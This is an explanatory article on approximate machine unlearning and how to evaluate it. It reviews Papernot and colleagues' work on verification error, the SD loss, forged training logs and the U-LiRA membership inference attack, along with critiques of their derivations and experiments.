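# Nicolas Papernot on approximate machine unlearning and how to evaluate it

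## What does it mean for a trained model to forget an example?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to make a trained model forget some of its training examples. The obvious way is to delete those examples and train a new model from scratch. This is very expensive for a large model, so researchers have proposed many shortcuts that adjust the existing model instead. Anyone who uses a shortcut then has to check whether the model has really forgotten the examples, and it is not obvious what to check.

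Nicolas Papernot has worked on this problem since at least 2019. He is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Toronto and a faculty member at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*. He is the last author of two papers on checking whether unlearning worked. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) studied the distance between an unlearned model's internal numbers and those of a retrained one in *Unrolling SGD*, presented at the IEEE security conference EuroS&P in 2022. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, attacked unlearned models to see whether traces of the deleted examples remained. That paper appeared at the IEEE conference SaTML in 2025 and lists Google DeepMind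 as the affiliation of all five authors.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, for instance if they have withdrawn consent or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. This "right to be forgotten" has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some scientific research. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, described it as one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights.

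Lawyers are still debating whether the right extends to trained models, though machine learning papers often assume that it does. In an opinion, the EDPB (2024) took a middle position. It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators should judge case by case whether someone could extract it by reasonable means. Networks memorise part of their training data, and researchers have extracted personal information from some of them, so people have a reason to want deletion whatever the law requires.

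Erasing the record from the database does nothing about this, because of how training works. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training starts from some initial weights and changes them in small steps. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure, each step follows the rule

$$\mathbf{w}_{t+1} = \mathbf{w}_t - \eta \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{w}}\right|_{\mathbf{w}_t,\,\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t}$$

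where $\mathbf{w}_t$ stands for the weights before the step, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t$ for a small batch of training examples, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions on the batch get worse. The derivative (the gradient) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the weights the other way, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ controls.

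Deleting a batch after a training step doesn't undo the step's changes to the weights. Every later gradient depends on those weights, including gradients computed from other people's data. Subtracting an example's own gradients at the end of training therefore doesn't remove its influence on other gradients. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019), which Papernot co-wrote, gave this as one of the main reasons unlearning is hard, and added that nobody had a practical way to measure what a single example contributes to the weights of a deep network.

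### Exact unlearning

Retraining a model without an example can produce many different sets of weights, so forgetting can't be defined as having the same weights as a retrained model. SGD processes the examples in random order, and even ten examples allow 3,628,800 orders in one pass. Even when the order is fixed, floating-point rounding can lead two runs on the same data to different weights. A difference in weights between an unlearned model and a retrained one may therefore have nothing to do with the deleted example.

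The definition has to compare distributions instead. Let $D$ be the training set, $\mathbf{x}^*$ the example to forget, and $D'$ the training set without it. Write $\mathcal{H}_D$ for the distribution of all models that the training procedure could return on $D$, and $\mathcal{H}_{D'}$ for the same thing on $D'$. An unlearning process $U$ takes a trained model and the example and returns a new model. Thudi and colleagues call $U$ exact if

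$$U(\mathcal{H}_D, \mathbf{x}^*) = \mathcal{H}_{D'}$$

so that training on the example and then unlearning it produces the same models, with the same probabilities, as never having used it. They point out that the definition has two readings. One can treat a model as a list of weights or as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and two networks with different weights can compute the same mapping. Equality of the weight distributions is the stricter demand.

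Retraining from scratch meets both versions by construction, so it is the standard of comparison. But it is expensive, and deletion requests arrive more than once. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4.

Bourtoule and colleagues found a procedure that gives the same guarantee with less computation. Their scheme, SISA (for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), divides the training data into $S$ separate shards and trains one model on each independently. The models vote on every prediction. Since each example lies in only one shard, a single deletion request affects only one model. The scheme also cuts each shard into $R$ slices and adds them to training one at a time, saving a copy of the weights before each addition. To forget an example in slice 30, the operator restores the weights saved before that slice was added and resumes training without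 the example.

This is $S(R+1)/2$ times faster than starting over for one request in the best case, where the example is in the last slice. With the 20 shards and 50 slices of the main experiments, it would be 510 times faster. The measured gains were far smaller because several requests at once affect several shards, and most of them do not fall in a last slice. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, SISA handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both datasets.

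SISA did worse on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of images. The speed-up was 1.36x for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. A model trained on only a twentieth of the data has few examples of each class to learn from, and voting recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points. SISA also needs storage for all the saved copies, and an operator has to adopt it before training begins. Hayes and colleagues doubt that it is practical for today's large models, because running a whole ensemble of them takes a lot of computation, and requests that scatter across the shards bring the computation needed for unlearning closer to that of full retraining.

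Differential privacy is a family of training methods that cap how much any one example can change the resulting model. The cap is written $\varepsilon$. Any cap above zero still allows some influence, so these methods fall short of exact unlearning, which allows none. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ would remove that influence, but the model could then not learn anything from its data.

### Removing influence and suppressing output

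Exact unlearning is a guarantee about how a model was produced, but people often want it to stop the model from producing certain content. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these two aims. A. Feder Cooper and Katherine Lee led the project, a collaboration of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers. Papernot is the last of its 37 authors, who also include Hayes, Shumailov and Triantafillou from the 2024 paper.

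They call the first aim removal, meaning that the training data no longer affects the model, and the second suppression, meaning that some content no longer appears in its outputs. Removal does not guarantee suppression, because models generalise. If an operator deletes every record that contains a particular phone number and retrains, the new model may still produce the number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey, because people had shared their own photographs from places such as Disney World. Similarly, if a user enters a few public details about someone whose data was removed, the model may infer that person's health status from similar people whose data stayed.

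Suppression leaves the data's influence on the model intact. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognize Spiderman. Retraining a model to avoid a topic makes the unwanted output less likely but guarantees nothing more. Supposedly forgotten facts can also resurface. Microsoft and UMass researchers recovered them in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

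Whether removal or suppression matters depends on the complaint. Someone who never agreed to the use of their data has a case for removal, even if the model would never reproduce any of it. But in a 2019 case about Google, the EU's Court of Justice accepted something close to suppression. The company had to keep certain links out of search results in EU countries but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. The two Papernot papers are about removal. A model that passed their tests perfectly would resemble one never trained on the example, but it may still produce output that the person who asked for deletion would object to.

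### Approximate unlearning and how to measure it

Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close, not equal. Hayes and colleagues call it "inexact" unlearning. They split the training data into a forget set, the examples to unlearn, and a retain set, everything else. An algorithm then changes the trained model's weights. It might run gradient descent backwards on the forget set to raise the loss on those examples, or train a little longer on the retain set alone. Another method, amnesiac machine learning, logs every update during training and later reverses the ones that involved the forgotten data.

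Such an algorithm should take less computation than retraining, leave the model about as accurate as before, and produce something similar to a retrained model. Computation and accuracy are fairly easy to measure, but the field has no agreed measure of similarity, and researchers often introduce a new method with its own measure of success. Thudi and colleagues sorted the measures in use by 2021 into four kinds.

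The simplest measure is the $\ell_2$ distance, the straight-line distance between the unlearned model's weights and those of a model retrained without the example. Thudi and colleagues named this the verification error and made it the focus of their paper. Its most obvious drawback is that it requires the retrained model, and anyone who has that model could use it instead of the unlearned one. The randomness of training also makes the result noisy. Hayes and colleagues add that nobody knows how small a distance is small enough, and that reordering the neurons inside a network can move its weights a long way without changing its outputs.

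A second kind of measure accounts for the randomness by comparing distributions of weights. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another. This is closer to the definition of exact unlearning, but estimating the distributions requires many retrained models, while the $\ell_2$ distance requires only one.

Third, one can try to prove a limit on how much the weights could reveal about the forgotten example. These bounds use the mathematics of differential privacy, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ that cap the leakage. A proof is worth more than an experiment, but one is usually unavailable because the theory concentrates on convex problems, whose loss has no misleading local minima, and training a deep network is not a convex problem. This has not changed much since. A review of open problems in statistics,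 *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods as still poorly understood.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Papernot and two co-authors raised a more basic objection to judging a model by its weights. They showed that different batches of data can produce nearly the same gradient. A dishonest operator could therefore replace each batch in the training log that contains the deleted example with another that has almost the same effect, and present the unchanged model as one that never used the example. They concluded that unlearning is only well defined as a property of the algorithm, and that an outsider would have to audit how the operator ran it. This is a strong objection to any definition based on one finished set of weights, but a weaker one to the equality of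 distributions above, which already describes a procedure. Even under that definition, a user who receives one model can't confirm from its weights which procedure produced it.

The fourth kind of measure uses the model's outputs rather than its weights. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. In the classic version, the attacker trains several "shadow" models with the same algorithm as the target and similar data. Because the attacker chose the training sets, they know which examples each shadow model has seen. They can then train a classifier to distinguish outputs on seen examples from outputs on unseen ones, and apply it to the target. To test unlearning, the attacker is given examples that the model has either unlearned or never seen, and has to guess which. If unlearned and retrained models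 had the same distribution, no attacker could do better than chance.

The simpler attacks need no retraining, which helps explain their popularity. But an attack can wrongly flag an example as a training member even on a model properly retrained without it, so lowering the attack's score is not the same as forgetting. And when an attack does no better than chance, the reason may be good unlearning or a poor attack. Hayes and colleagues suspected poor attacks. Most attacks in the unlearning literature applied one decision rule to all examples, while theirs fits a separate rule to each.

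## How far is an unlearned model from one retrained without the data?

If $\mathbf{w}''$ stands for the weights of the approximately unlearned model and $\mathbf{w}'$ for those of the retrained model, the verification error is

$$v = \lVert \mathbf{w}'' - \mathbf{w}' \rVert_2$$

Thudi and colleagues focused on this distance because they thought a small $v$ would imply good results on many other measures. Two models with identical weights give identical outputs, and on any finite set of inputs the outputs converge as $v$ shrinks to zero. A large $v$ doesn't imply different outputs, though, because reordering a model's neurons changes its weights but not its outputs.

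### What a small distance guarantees

Exact unlearning is defined by comparing distributions, so the distance between two particular models isn't enough. Thudi and colleagues therefore looked for a link between $v$ and the probability density of the final weights, written $\mathbb{P}''$ after unlearning and $\mathbb{P}'$ after retraining.

Suppose that training starts from fixed weights $\mathbf{w}_0$ and goes through the data in some order $I$, one example at a time. Without rounding noise, the final weights would depend only on $\mathbf{w}_0$ and $I$. Noise spreads this single point into a cloud. Retraining in the same order without the deleted example produces another cloud. If the noise is the same in both cases, the clouds have the same shape and differ only in position, and the distance between their centres is the verification error for that order. Let $L$ be the steepest slope of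 the density (its Lipschitz constant). Shifting a cloud by some distance then changes the density at any point by at most $L$ times that distance. Averaging over all orders gives

$$|\mathbb{P}''(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbb{P}'(\mathbf{w})| \le L \cdot v \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{w}$$

where $v$ is now the average verification error.

The proof needs a batch size of 1, although the main experiments used batches of 32 to 128. It also needs equal noise in both runs, although the retrained model takes one step fewer per pass through the data. Finally, it needs an unlearning update that depends only on the initial weights and the data order. Amnesiac machine learning breaks this last condition because it reverses gradients taken at intermediate weights, which already contain noise.

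Thudi and colleagues then wrote that a bound $b$ on the density gap implies a guarantee similar to differential privacy, with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = b$, but this doesn't follow. With $\varepsilon = 0$, differential privacy limits how much the probability of any event, such as a certain weight being positive, can differ between the two models. An event's probability is the density added up over a whole region, so gaps that are tiny at every point can add up to a large one. For example, two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1,000 and centres 10,000 apart never rise above 0.0004, so their densities never differ by more than that. Yet you can almost always tell which curve a draw came from by checking which side of the midpoint it falls on. Thudi and colleagues did warn that their assumptions about noise rule out strict privacy guarantees, but this problem would remain even if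 those assumptions held.

The argument works if we assume that the training noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ in every weight. The probability of any event then differs by at most $v/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4\,v/s$, so the bound depends on how large $v$ is relative to the noise. Once $v$ exceeds about $2.5\,s$, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

### Reversing an example's gradients

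To find an unlearning update that meets their conditions, Thudi and colleagues expanded SGD as a Taylor series around the initial weights. Write $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}, \hat{\mathbf{x}})$ for the gradient at weights $\mathbf{w}$ on batch $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The first two steps are

$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \mathbf{w}_0 - \eta \nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_0, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_0), \qquad \mathbf{w}_2 = \mathbf{w}_1 - \eta \nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_1, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_1)$$

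The second gradient depends on $\mathbf{w}_1$, and so on the first batch. To separate the two, one approximates it by the gradient at $\mathbf{w}_0$ plus a correction that uses the Hessian $\mathbf{H}_1$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_1$. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. This gives

$$\mathbf{w}_2 \approx \mathbf{w}_0 - \eta \nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_0, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_0) - \eta \nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_0, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_1) + \eta^2\, \mathbf{H}_1 \nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_0, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_0)$$

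A model that never saw $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_0$ would have the weights $\mathbf{w}_0 - \eta \nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_0, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_1)$. Adding back $\eta \nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_0, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_0)$ removes one of the two terms that contain the forgotten batch and leaves the Hessian term behind.

Longer training runs have the same structure. If training makes $m$ passes through the data with batches of size $b$, the example $\mathbf{x}^*$ contributes the same initial gradient $m$ times, each time divided by $b$. *Single-gradient unlearning* adds all of these back at once:

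$$\mathbf{w}'' = \mathbf{w}_t + \frac{\eta m}{b} \nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_0, \mathbf{x}^*)$$

This takes one gradient computation. Removing the Hessian terms as well would take far more computation. Even if the example appears in only one batch, $t-1$ of the leading Hessian terms involve that batch, one for almost every training step, and each takes at least as long to compute as a gradient. With a batch size of 1, removing them would take about as much work as the original training, and with a batch size of $b$, about $1/b$ as much.

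### Estimating the distance without retraining

Since the Hessian terms are what the method leaves behind, Thudi and colleagues used their size to predict $v$. They kept only the terms in $\eta^2$, on the grounds that higher powers of a small learning rate hardly matter:

$$\eta^2 \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \mathbf{H}_i \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} \nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_0, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j)$$

They assumed that the weights move steadily during training and replaced the inner sum with $i/t$ of the total change, $\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_0$. A Hessian can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, $\sigma$. Adding up $i/t$ over all the steps gives $(t-1)/2$. The largest $\sigma$ seen in training would make the bound loose, so they used the average, $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$. The result is the unlearning error:

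$$e = \eta^2 \cdot \lVert \mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_0 \rVert_2 \cdot \sigma_{\text{avg}} \cdot \frac{t-1}{2}$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight change of 2, an average singular value of 10 and 1,001 steps, $e = 0.0001 \times 2 \times 10 \times 500 = 1$. An operator can calculate this without a retrained model and before unlearning anything.

The derivation seems to contain an error. To first order, the total weight change is the sum of the gradients multiplied by $-\eta$, so replacing the gradients with the weight change requires dividing by $\eta$. The formula would then contain $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$, and the example would give 100. $e$ also errs in the other direction, because it includes the second-order effects of every batch, though only a fraction $2/t$ of those terms involve the forgotten one. So $e$ is not a usable estimate of the size of $v$. It may still rank models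 correctly, provided they share a learning rate.

### Training a model to be easier to unlearn

The formula also suggests how to prepare a model for later deletion requests. Training for fewer steps lowers $e$ almost in proportion, but makes the model less accurate. Thudi and colleagues also tried weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, but it gave no consistent benefit and usually raised $e$. A model's final weights can be small and still be far from its initial ones.

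Their own proposal was the standard deviation (SD) loss. It adds a penalty to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SD} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \gamma \sqrt{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \left(M(\mathbf{x})_i - \mu\right)^2}$$

Here $M(\mathbf{x})_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$, $\mu$ is the average score over the $c$ classes, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the scores spread apart.

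They explained the idea with a linear classifier that has two classes, one training example and equal initial scores. Cross-entropy alone keeps pushing the two scores apart without limit. The penalty stops this at a finite gap $\epsilon$, and the shortest move in weight space that produces this gap has length $\epsilon/(\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert)$, so a smaller gap requires less movement. But if the penalty is too strong, the classifier no longer prefers the right answer. The gap that minimizes the loss is about 1.1 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and zero from $\gamma = 1$ upwards.

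The results on real networks were mixed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the strongest penalty cut the unlearning error of the image network ResNet-18 from 132 to 11.5, but accuracy fell from 77% to 35%. A mild penalty ($\gamma = 1$) lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and unlearning error by only 23%. The paper's summary reports an accuracy loss of under three points, which is true only of the milder settings.

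DistilBERT, a small language model that the team trained to classify film reviews, did much better. Its verification error fell from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at about 92%. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy to 85% but barely lowered $v$ further. It is unclear why the language model did so much better, though it started from a network already trained on other text.

### How good is the estimate?

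Thudi and colleagues compared $e$ with $v$ across 160 training set-ups, varying the network, batch size, penalty and amount of earlier training. The correlation was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100. It was 0.998 for DistilBERT, where only the penalty varied. The estimate also worked for amnesiac unlearning, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.81, even though the theoretical bound doesn't cover that method.

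This is good evidence that $e$ can rank training set-ups. Some of the other correlations are weaker evidence. In one test the team followed a single ResNet-18 run and found a correlation of 0.93 as the number of steps grew, but any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. The correlations also don't show how much the unlearning step helped. Measuring that would require comparing $v$ with the distance between the model before unlearning and the retrained one.

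These tests also used a "retrained" model that had already learned from the "forgotten" examples. The team first trained a model on the full dataset, for 10 to 80 passes across the 160 set-ups. Starting from those weights, they trained one copy on a further series of batches and another on the same series without the first batch. The second copy served as the retrained model. The experiment therefore tests whether one can undo a single late training step. Someone who asks a company to delete their data wants every earlier use of it undone too, and the errors in that case could be much larger.

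The paper's formulas are also inconsistent about where to take the gradient. The method section takes it at the initial weights $\mathbf{w}_0$, as the bound requires, while the evaluation section takes it at the final weights. The two gradients can be very different, because a model that has learned an example well usually has a small gradient on it. If the experiments followed the evaluation formula, they tested ordinary gradient ascent, to which the bound does not apply.

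The team also simplified training by leaving out momentum, learning-rate schedules and data augmentation, because the derivation covers only plain SGD with a constant learning rate. With those features, the same ResNet-18 code reaches 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 77%.

### What weight distance can't establish

Even if we know $v$ accurately, we still have to decide how small it needs to be. Thudi and colleagues thought this would depend on what the user wants from unlearning.

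The distance also barely correlates with what an attacker can learn. The team trained 27 sets of original, retrained and amnesiac-unlearned models and compared $v$ with the privacy risk score, which estimates from a model's outputs how likely it is that an example was in the training data. The correlations were −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. Single-gradient unlearning roughly halved the risk score without any SD penalty. Adding the penalty greatly reduced $v$ but had no consistent effect on the score. It is unclear from these results which measure is at fault. A model may be close to the retrained one and still leak information, or the score may be too crude to detect the improvement.

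Thudi and Papernot raised a more serious objection with Hengrui Jia and Ilia Shumailov in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. An operator can swap the batches in the training log without changing the model, which they called forging. Forging is possible because SGD averages the gradients in a batch, and the variance of an average shrinks as the batch grows, so large random batches all push the weights in nearly the same direction. The paper appeared a month after *Unrolling SGD* and counted it among the works with a faulty definition of unlearning.

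They tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For a step that had used the deleted example, they drew random batches without it and kept the one that led closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining distance was about $10^{-6}$. When they could draw on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the distance was still below $10^{-4}$.

If this works at every step, the operator could report a verification error of almost zero without changing anything, so the authors wanted auditors to check the algorithm instead. Cryptographic proofs of computation might help, but an operator could correctly run the computation on forged batches, so the auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

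The experiment provides weaker support than the conclusion needs. At the learning rate used, one image in a batch of 1,000 moves the weights by its gradient times 0.00001, so a discrepancy of $10^{-6}$ may not be negligible compared with the influence the operator is supposed to remove. The auditor must tolerate some discrepancy because different hardware rounds numbers differently, but the authors accept that a stricter check might catch their attack. Their main theorem also assumes an operator who can choose the batch size and collect new data without limit.

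Forging matters most when an operator has to convince somebody else. An honest operator can still check whether a shortcut works by retraining a small model and measuring $v$. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that outsiders generally cannot audit definitions based on a retrained model. It proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be forgotten, which requires no retrained model.

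### Later work on weight distance

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, extended the analysis to pruned networks, in which most weights are set to zero. They call the distance to the retrained model the "unlearning error", and their bound on it has the same form as $e$, including the $\eta^2$, but counts only the remaining weights. They argued that pruning a model first should make unlearning easier. On CIFAR-10, approximate methods came closer to retraining as more of a ResNet-18 was pruned, and a version that encourages sparsity during unlearning improved the efficacy of simple fine-tuning by 77%.

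But Jia and colleagues measured that efficacy by accuracy on the forget set and a simple membership attack, not by distance between weights. Their results therefore support pruning more than they support the explanation for why it works. An upper bound on the distance can fall without the true distance falling, and a pruned model has fewer weights that can differ.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) took image classifiers that had supposedly unlearned a set of unusual aeroplane pictures and trained them a little more on the retain set alone. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, although the extra training included none of those pictures. A model retrained from scratch stayed at 50%. The unlearned models had evidently kept the information in their weights, even though their outputs looked right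 before the extra training.

The models that best resisted relearning were those whose weights had moved furthest from the original model. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods that deliberately push the weights away from the original, and these resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. This raises a concern about the SD loss, which keeps training close to its starting point, so the original, unlearned and retrained models may all lie close together. An unlearned model could then have a small $v$, which measures distance to the retrained model, while also being close to the original, which predicted relearning. Nobody seems to have tested whether models trained with the SD loss relearn more easily.

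*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly blends the trained weights with random ones, which with enough repetitions returns the model to something like an untrained state. But relearning tests have limits too. In experiments on image generators, *UNO* (2025) found that resistance to relearning depended strongly on the dataset. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class after a relearning attack than a properly retrained model did.

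## Why do common membership tests overstate the privacy that unlearning gives?

Hayes and colleagues judged unlearning by what an attacker can learn from a model's outputs, which weight distance hardly predicts. They described the test as a game in which a challenger trains a model, chooses a forget set and runs the unlearning algorithm on it. The challenger then flips a fair coin to pick either an example from the forget set or one that the model never saw. The attacker receives the example and the unlearned model, and has to say whether the example came from the forget set.

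If unlearning were perfect, no attacker could expect to guess correctly more than half the time. But someone who guessed by flipping a coin would also score about 50%, even if the operator had not unlearned anything. So a low score is reassuring only if the attack is strong, and Hayes and colleagues argued that researchers had been testing their unlearning methods with weak attacks.

### One rule for all examples

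Most of these tests were population attacks, which apply a single decision rule to every example. In a version by Kurmanji and colleagues, the attacker collects the unlearned model's losses on half of the forget set and on an equal number of unseen examples, trains a classifier to separate the two groups, and measures its accuracy on the remaining examples. Jia and colleagues, who proposed pruning models before unlearning, trained their classifier on retained and unseen examples, then counted how many forgotten ones it labelled as unseen. Because that classifier was not trained on any forgotten examples, it may miss traces that differ from the usual signs of membership.

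A single rule works poorly when examples differ a lot. A model may be confident about a clear photo of a dog that it has never seen, and unsure about a strange one that it trained on. Suppose that two examples have the following average scores, where a higher score means that the model is more confident in the right answer:

| | Average score if unlearned | Average score if never seen |
|---|---|---|
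| Example A | 2 | 0 |
| Example B | 0 | 2 |

Scores from individual models vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. When an attacker pools the two examples, half of the unlearned scores cluster around 2 and half around 0. The never-seen scores are distributed the same way, so no rule based on the score alone can exceed 50% accuracy.

A per-example attack uses a separate rule for each example. For A, the attacker guesses "unlearned" if the score is above 1, and for B it guesses "unlearned" if the score is below 1. A guess is wrong only if the score is more than one standard deviation from its average in the wrong direction, so the attacker is right about 84% of the time.

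Many unlearning methods deliberately raise the loss on the forget set. If they overshoot, the model does worse on an example than if it had never seen it, as in Example B.

### How U-LiRA works

Hayes and colleagues based their per-example attack, U-LiRA, on the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues. LiRA compares models that trained on an example with models that didn't. In U-LiRA, the models that trained on the example also unlearn it before the comparison. To attack a single example, the attacker takes these steps:

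1. Train many shadow models on datasets that contain the example, and run the unlearning algorithm on each of them to forget it.
2. Train an equal number of shadow models without the example.
3. Record the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the example's correct label, and rescale it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This spreads out probabilities close to 1, so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.
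4. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$ to the scores from models that unlearned the example, and another with $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ to the scores from models that never saw it.
5. Compute the target model's score $o$ on the example, and compare how likely it is under the two curves:

$$P(\text{unlearned}) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

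If example A scores 1.5, this gives 73%. The attacker guesses "unlearned" whenever the result is above 50%.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test is more powerful than this likelihood comparison when the attacker knows both distributions exactly. U-LiRA only approximates that test, because it reduces each model to a single number and assumes these numbers follow bell curves, which sometimes fit badly.

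The U-LiRA attacker needs the training algorithm, the unlearning algorithm, data like the target's, and enough computing power to train all the shadow models. Hayes and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic in most settings. They assumed it because people who propose unlearning methods rarely specify which attacker they are defending against, and because privacy is about the worst case, so a test should come as close as possible to the best attack. This makes sense for evaluating a method. An operator has this knowledge and can run the attack on its own models. But a high U-LiRA score doesn't mean that a stranger who can only query the model could attack it as successfully.

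### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The team trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so each image was used to train about 128 models. They then ran each unlearning algorithm on 40 forget sets per model, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Every forget set contained 200 images from the same class, a setting that had been especially hard for attackers in Kurmanji and colleagues' work. Half of the unlearned models were shadow models and half were targets. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, U-LiRA used 128 shadow models that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never seen it.

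Two of the seven unlearning methods the team tested did best. SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, alternates between pushing the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeping them close to the original model's on the retain set. It then selects the point in training at which the error on the forget set best matches the error on similar unseen images. The sparsity method of Jia and colleagues trains the model a little longer on the retain set, with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero.

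Before any unlearning, both the population attack and U-LiRA were right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or the sparsity method, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to successful forgetting because guessing would be right 50% of the time. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger, which puts its accuracy at no more than about 65%. So the best methods removed much of the signal, but less than the weaker test suggested. In a smaller experiment on a language model, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for most kinds of data.

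The setup favored the population attack, which was the best of several the team tried and could learn from the target model's own outputs on known forgotten and unseen images. U-LiRA had to rely on shadow models. The two attacks did equally well before unlearning, probably because ordinary training raises a model's confidence in nearly every example it uses, so one rule is enough. Unlearning can raise confidence in some examples and lower it in others, as with A and B, which gives an advantage to an attack with a separate rule for each example.

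The numbers are harder to interpret because Hayes and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 40 unlearned models from each original on the same side of the split. If they didn't, some shadow models shared an original with the target, which would make U-LiRA look stronger than it would be for an outsider.

The paper's experiment also differs from its pseudo-code, which compares unlearned models with retrained ones. In the experiment, the models that had never seen an image had also gone through unlearning, on other images. An algorithm that distorted the outputs on forgotten and unseen images in the same way would pass this test, even if the resulting model was nothing like a retrained one.

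### Are cheap attacks still useful?

Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so Hayes and colleagues suggested that a low-compute attack may be enough to tell which of two methods is better. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) cited this result to justify using simple attacks. But *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the choice of attack can change the ranking, so relying on a low-compute attack seems risky when two methods have similar scores.

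Attacks that use little compute are worse at measuring how much leakage remains. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) compared U-LiRA with an aggregate attack across 54 combinations of method and setting on each of three datasets. The aggregate attack detected less leakage than U-LiRA in 48 combinations on CIFAR-10 and 53 on CIFAR-100. When the task was to forget individual CIFAR-10 images instead of whole classes, U-LiRA could not distinguish any of the methods from the original model.

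There were exceptions, such as one test on the third dataset in which U-LiRA scored 50.6, about chance, while the simpler aggregate attack scored 68.6. Either U-LiRA missed some leakage or the aggregate attack picked up something other than membership. Running both attacks takes little more compute than running U-LiRA alone, so it seems worth doing.

### Choosing vulnerable targets

*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) still describes U-LiRA as the strongest per-example benchmark for unlearning, but a newer attack, RULI, builds on it. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues introduced RULI in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference.

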